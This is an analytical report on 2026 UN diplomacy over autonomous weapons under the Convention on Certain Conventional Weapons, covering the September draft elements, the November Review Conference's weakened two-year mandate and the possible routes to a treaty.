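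States agreed that they cannot transfer responsibility for decisions to a machine. The December draft also required them to have effective internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting possible violations. In September the chair shortened one paragraph on states' obligations, to avoid "interfering in internal matters". France's delegate listed the practical side of accountability among the subjects that still need work. The loss of traceability makes accountability harder, since an investigator with no record of why a weapon selected a target may be unable to tell a commander's mistake from a software fault.

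### Who weakened the text

The text was not yet public when AFP reported the agreement, but Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, had already accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken it. According to Human Rights Watch, the United States and Russia were among the states that insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. Austria complained that a few delegations, which it did not name, had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute.

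The public record partly supports this charge. On the Thursday, South Korea and Canada were ready to accept the draft, and France could live with it. Russia wanted more "fine-tuning", and the United States wanted to work on how the draft described the law. But states discussed the paragraphs on the human role informally that night, so the record does not show who removed which words. Türkiye, among the other governments with objections, was uneasy about the word "must" and agreed to it only on the understanding that it refers to obligations each state already has.

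The American delegate described the work as a technical exercise, and said that states belong to different treaties and that the text should present something as law only if it is law. Afterwards the United States said the group had simply needed more time on some subjects, including how the law applies to these weapons and when states should review modified ones.

This explanation is plausible for the rule on effects that cannot be limited, which appears in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that the United States has not joined. It is less convincing for ethics and reliability, which states could have kept as recommendations without calling them law. Russia's stated reason for wanting less was more basic. It still sees no convincing case for any additional restrictions or prohibitions.

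Supporters of a treaty accepted the result because they wanted something to negotiate from. By the end of the session 76 states favoured negotiations, including 70 of the 128 CCW parties. Norway argued that negotiators could settle the missing points later: "We just needed a starting point, and now we have one." Accepting the text was a reasonable risk, since blocking the report would have left them with no agreed text. But under the consensus rule, the governments that had removed those points could keep them out again.

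### Compared with the Guterres and Red Cross proposals

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC)'s *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, published in June 2026, proposes prohibiting unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly. States would restrict all others by type of target, area, duration, situation and scale. In a working paper for the September session, ICRC (2026) proposed limiting these other weapons to "military objectives by nature". A tank is a military objective by nature, but a house that soldiers are using as a headquarters is one only because of that use, which a machine could easily misjudge.

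| Weapon | Guterres, 2023 | Agreed text, September 2026 | Red Cross, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon that can never be used lawfully | Banned if unsupervised; otherwise depends on the reading | Use ruled out, as under existing law | Banned |
| Weapon with unpredictable effects | No separate ban | No separate ban | Banned |
| Supervised drone that hunts enemy soldiers | Regulated | Allowed within humanitarian law | Banned |
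| Ship's missile defence, crew watching | Regulated | Allowed with control and human judgment | Restricted |
| The same system, nobody watching | Banned or regulated, depending on the reading | Depends on what counts as control | Restricted |

The third row shows the largest difference. Soldiers are usually lawful targets, so a ban on autonomous weapons that target them would go further than humanitarian law does. Sri Lanka and the Holy See asked for such a ban during the last session and did not get it. Oddly, the ban would still allow a weapon to attack a tank and kill the crew inside. But it would be easier to apply than a test of human control, since it depends on what the weapon attacks and not on how closely someone is watching. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) returned to the argument on its blog on 3 December in *Machines should not make life and death decisions*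 (2026).

On one reading of Guterres's ambiguous sentence, weapons without human control should be banned because they cannot comply with the law. In the agreed text, states accepted something close to the premise that such weapons cannot comply, but they have not banned any weapons because of it.

The text does not fully meet any of the four parts of Guterres's recommendation. The group finished it in 2026, but it is not a treaty and sets no date for one. It is not binding, and the group asked the Review Conference to endorse its elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". Its prohibition mostly restates existing law and no longer covers making or transferring the weapons. The text comes closest on regulation, because its measures cover a broad class of systems, including some that Guterres may have wanted to ban. However, states are free to ignore any measure that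 the law does not already require.

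## The November 2026 Review Conference and the missed date

In August 2026 Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, the Red Cross president, renewed their 2023 appeal for a treaty on autonomous weapons. With about four months left, states could hardly finish a treaty in 2026, but they could still agree to start negotiating one. The obvious place to agree was the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. Richard Lennane, a disarmament adviser at the Red Cross, said in October that states were responding to the appeal by "preparing draft mandates", according to Magnus Løvold's *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026). Løvold, who reported on the talks throughout, belongs to Lex International, which wants a treaty.

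Guterres asked states in 2023 to conclude a treaty by 2026, so a decision to start negotiating would have fallen short of his request. Some of the press overlooked the difference. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes 2026 as his deadline for "launching negotiations". The conference missed even that weaker deadline, because it did not launch treaty negotiations.

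### What states proposed

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had the most ambitious plan. They wanted an expert group to negotiate a new protocol, which would be an additional treaty under the CCW, and deliver a draft to the parties' annual meeting in 2027. They proposed building on the elements agreed in September and did not list any weapons to ban.

On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador chosen to chair one of the conference's main committees, proposed holding the talks over two years, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). His plan would have given negotiators only five more days in total than the one-year plan. Both plans would have given them more days a year than the old expert group's ten.

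| Plan | Backers | Length | Intended result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year track | Seven states led by Ireland | 25 days in 2027 | Binding protocol |
| Two-year track | Schialer, as committee chair | 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028 | Binding protocol |
| American plan | United States | Five years | Non-binding agreement |
| Mandate adopted on 21 November | All parties, by consensus | Two years | An instrument, legal force undecided |

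On 22 October, fifty states called for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises a report in the Guardian. France, Germany and Italy were among them, but the United Kingdom was not. The European Union also wanted an "ambitious negotiating mandate" but left the legal form of the result open, according to EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026). The EU's position allowed France and Germany to accept something short of a treaty.

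*U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) gives the length of the American plan as five years, which would have taken the talks to about the next review conference, due in 2031. The United States largely favours letting each state set its own controls in line with humanitarian law. On 29 October it voted against the First Committee's latest resolution, along with Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. It had voted for the 2023 resolution, but the latest one called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations", which the United States had opposed all along.

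Russia still opposed new rules of any kind. Maria Zakharova, its foreign ministry spokeswoman, said it was premature to claim that the time had come for "restrictive or prohibitive measures". Supporters of a treaty could not answer that objection by offering a longer timetable.

### How the proposal shrank

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day of the conference. It objected to the participation of observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, according to a Euronews report cited by EconoTimes. *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (Reuters, 2026) reports that some formal meetings were cancelled because of Russia's objections to the rules of procedure. CCW meetings were already fragile. The parties' 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will.

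Delegates did much of the bargaining in private, and the public record does not show who proposed which words. The most detailed account is Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Løvold supports a treaty, and some of the account rests on what delegates said in the corridors. But Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided over the conference, confirmed one central point, that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate".

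Supporters of a treaty started the week with a clear majority behind the plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states supported the one-year deadline. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Reuters put the number at around 100. Pakistan's delegation said on Tuesday that the decision on autonomous weapons would make or break the convention's credibility.

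By Thursday evening, all the operative parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark wording that someone does not accept. The text also included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". Another sentence suggested that the result would mainly clarify or codify existing law, with new rules only "where necessary".

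On Friday afternoon the draft called for a "framework protocol". According to Løvold, nobody seemed to know what that was, since the CCW is already a framework convention with five protocols attached. During the night, states changed this to an ordinary protocol, then to an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that would presumably be a protocol. They then removed the presumption that the instrument would be a protocol.

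At about two in the morning, states were considering a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Supporters had already given up any assurance that the instrument would be binding. Russia still objected, reportedly to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three the text contained neither term. The second objection is odd, because the convention's full title refers to prohibitions or restrictions on the use of certain weapons.

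The concessions went in one direction because of the consensus rule. The majority needed Russia's agreement to get any mandate, while Russia was willing to go without one. The United States also opposed a commitment to binding rules, but its diplomats had little need to block anything while Russia was refusing, so it is hard to tell whether the United States would have accepted the two o'clock text.

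### Why "elaborate" replaced "negotiate"

Delegates said informally that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to agree to "negotiations" of any kind. If so, the word "elaborate" let the Russians join the consensus without exceeding their instructions, because diplomats can elaborate any sort of document, while negotiating usually implies bargaining over commitments.

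The change of verb may matter less than it seems. In 2019, on Russia's own initiative, the General Assembly set up a committee to elaborate a convention on cybercrime, and it adopted the resulting treaty five years later. But the autonomous weapons mandate, unlike that committee's, does not specify a protocol or any other kind of treaty, and this omission matters more than the verb.

### What states agreed to do

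Under the mandate, states will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years. The previous mandate covered only the elements of an instrument (UNODA, 2025), so states have made some progress by moving from listing what an instrument might contain to writing one. The September text is an obvious first draft.

States asked the expert group to recommend whether the document should be legally binding, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026). A state that opposes a treaty would therefore have at least two chances to block one, first when the group decides whether to recommend a binding text and again when the parties meet to adopt it. A draft of the conference's final report put autonomous weapons on the provisional agenda for a 2028 meeting of the parties.

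Thöni still expects the two-tier approach to survive. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that he told the news agency AFP the group should work out which weapons humanitarian law can forbid and which ones states can regulate instead. But this is his view of the task, and states had removed the words that would have required the group to do this.

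The mandate therefore falls short of Guterres's recommendation on every element. Its two years run well past his 2026 deadline, the legal force is undecided, and states did not commit to a prohibition or regulation.

The outcome of the rest of the conference's business is less clear. A review conference is also supposed to examine how the convention and its existing protocols are working, and it normally ends with a final declaration. EconoTimes, relying on the public draft of the final report, reported that states had adopted one on 20 November. But it published the story on Friday afternoon, about twelve hours before the talks ended, and officials often draft such reports in advance, describing expected decisions as if they had already happened. The draft is therefore weak evidence that states adopted a declaration, particularly in a week when they had cancelled formal meetings.

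### Progress or failure

Thöni called the deal a significant achievement for humanitarian disarmament and said it showed that diplomacy could still produce concrete results. The Swiss foreign ministry called it a significant step forward in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Both had a stake in the conference, which had a Swiss president. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, also called the deal a "significant achievement", but said the glass could be seen as half full or half empty. She acknowledged that Guterres had hoped for a binding deal in 2026.

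Campaigners mostly focused on what the outcome lacked. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch called it disappointing and said that "the technology is racing ahead". Stop Killer Robots said the mandate "fails to chart a clear path" to a binding instrument. On 18 November, while negotiations were still under way, the International Committee of the Red Cross had urged governments in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to act without delay, so that people keep meaningful control over how force is used.

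The disagreement is partly about what to compare the outcome with. Thöni and Nakamitsu compared it with more than ten years of talks in which states had not even agreed to write an instrument, while the campaigners compared it with a treaty and with what was happening in war. Activists told the Associated Press that armed drones able to strike on their own were already in use in a few places, though not yet widely. If so, two years could make a considerable difference, since armies are likely to resist giving up weapons they have come to rely on.

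Løvold slightly overstates the outcome in concluding that Russia and the United States got what they had sought. The United States wanted five years of work towards a non-binding agreement, but accepted two years of work towards one that could still be binding. In October Løvold had also expected the two countries to seek an extension without a firm deadline, whereas the new mandate has a time limit. However, they kept their veto, which matters more than the timetable.

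Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots had urged states to reject any mandate that did not aim at a protocol, calling such a mandate "a meaningless waste of resources". The states that wanted a treaty accepted such a mandate anyway. Without a new mandate, the talks in Geneva would have lapsed when the old one ran out at the end of 2026. A diplomat from a country that supports new laws told Reuters that the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

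The new mandate also has a less obvious drawback for them, because governments that would not start a separate process before the old mandate expired now have the same reason to wait until 2028.

### The routes that remain

Supporters of a treaty can still pursue one through the CCW. If the expert group produced a suitable text, the parties could adopt it as the convention's sixth protocol. They last adopted a protocol in 2003, on unexploded munitions left behind by war, and last banned a type of weapon, blinding lasers, in 1995. This route keeps the main military powers in the negotiations, and they might follow rules they had helped to write, but each of them can weaken or block the text. Even if they all agreed, Russia or the United States could accept a protocol and then not join it.

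Supporters could also use Article 8 of the CCW, under which a majority of the parties can call a negotiating conference. They may have a majority, since 70 parties favoured negotiations in September. However, a government that favours negotiations may not want to force them on Russia and the United States. Guterres's successor, who takes office in January 2027, would have to convene the conference.

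Calling an Article 8 conference may also be easier than reaching agreement at one. The convention requires the conference to adopt new protocols in the same manner as the convention itself, which states adopted by consensus in 1980. Opponents who attended could argue that they still had a veto. If they stayed away, the others might agree quickly, but the resulting CCW protocol would lack the commitment of the states that mattered most.

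The General Assembly could open negotiations by majority vote and let the negotiators vote on the text too. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international weapons sales, at a conference that required consensus. The Assembly adopted it by vote less than a week later. China abstained but joined in 2020, so a power that stays out at first may join later.

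This route would also include countries outside the CCW. But the resolution that won 163 votes in October called for the CCW to negotiate, and some countries that voted for it would probably oppose moving the talks to New York or refuse to take part.

Finally, a group of willing states could write a treaty outside the UN, as others did with anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should be ready to consider this. It is the easiest way to get a strong text, because the organizers need not invite governments that dislike the aim. The treaty could include the ban on making and transferring weapons, which the expert group dropped, or the ban on targeting people that the Red Cross proposed.

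China, Russia and the United States joined neither the mine treaty nor the cluster munitions treaty. An autonomous weapons treaty without them would not directly restrain many of the armies most likely to use such weapons. If enough suppliers and partners joined, it could still limit where those armies buy parts, station equipment or find allies willing to operate with them. Public shame might be weaker than it was for mines, though, because a mine left in a field is plain evidence of what an army did, while a drone that chose its own target can look the same as one flown by a pilot.
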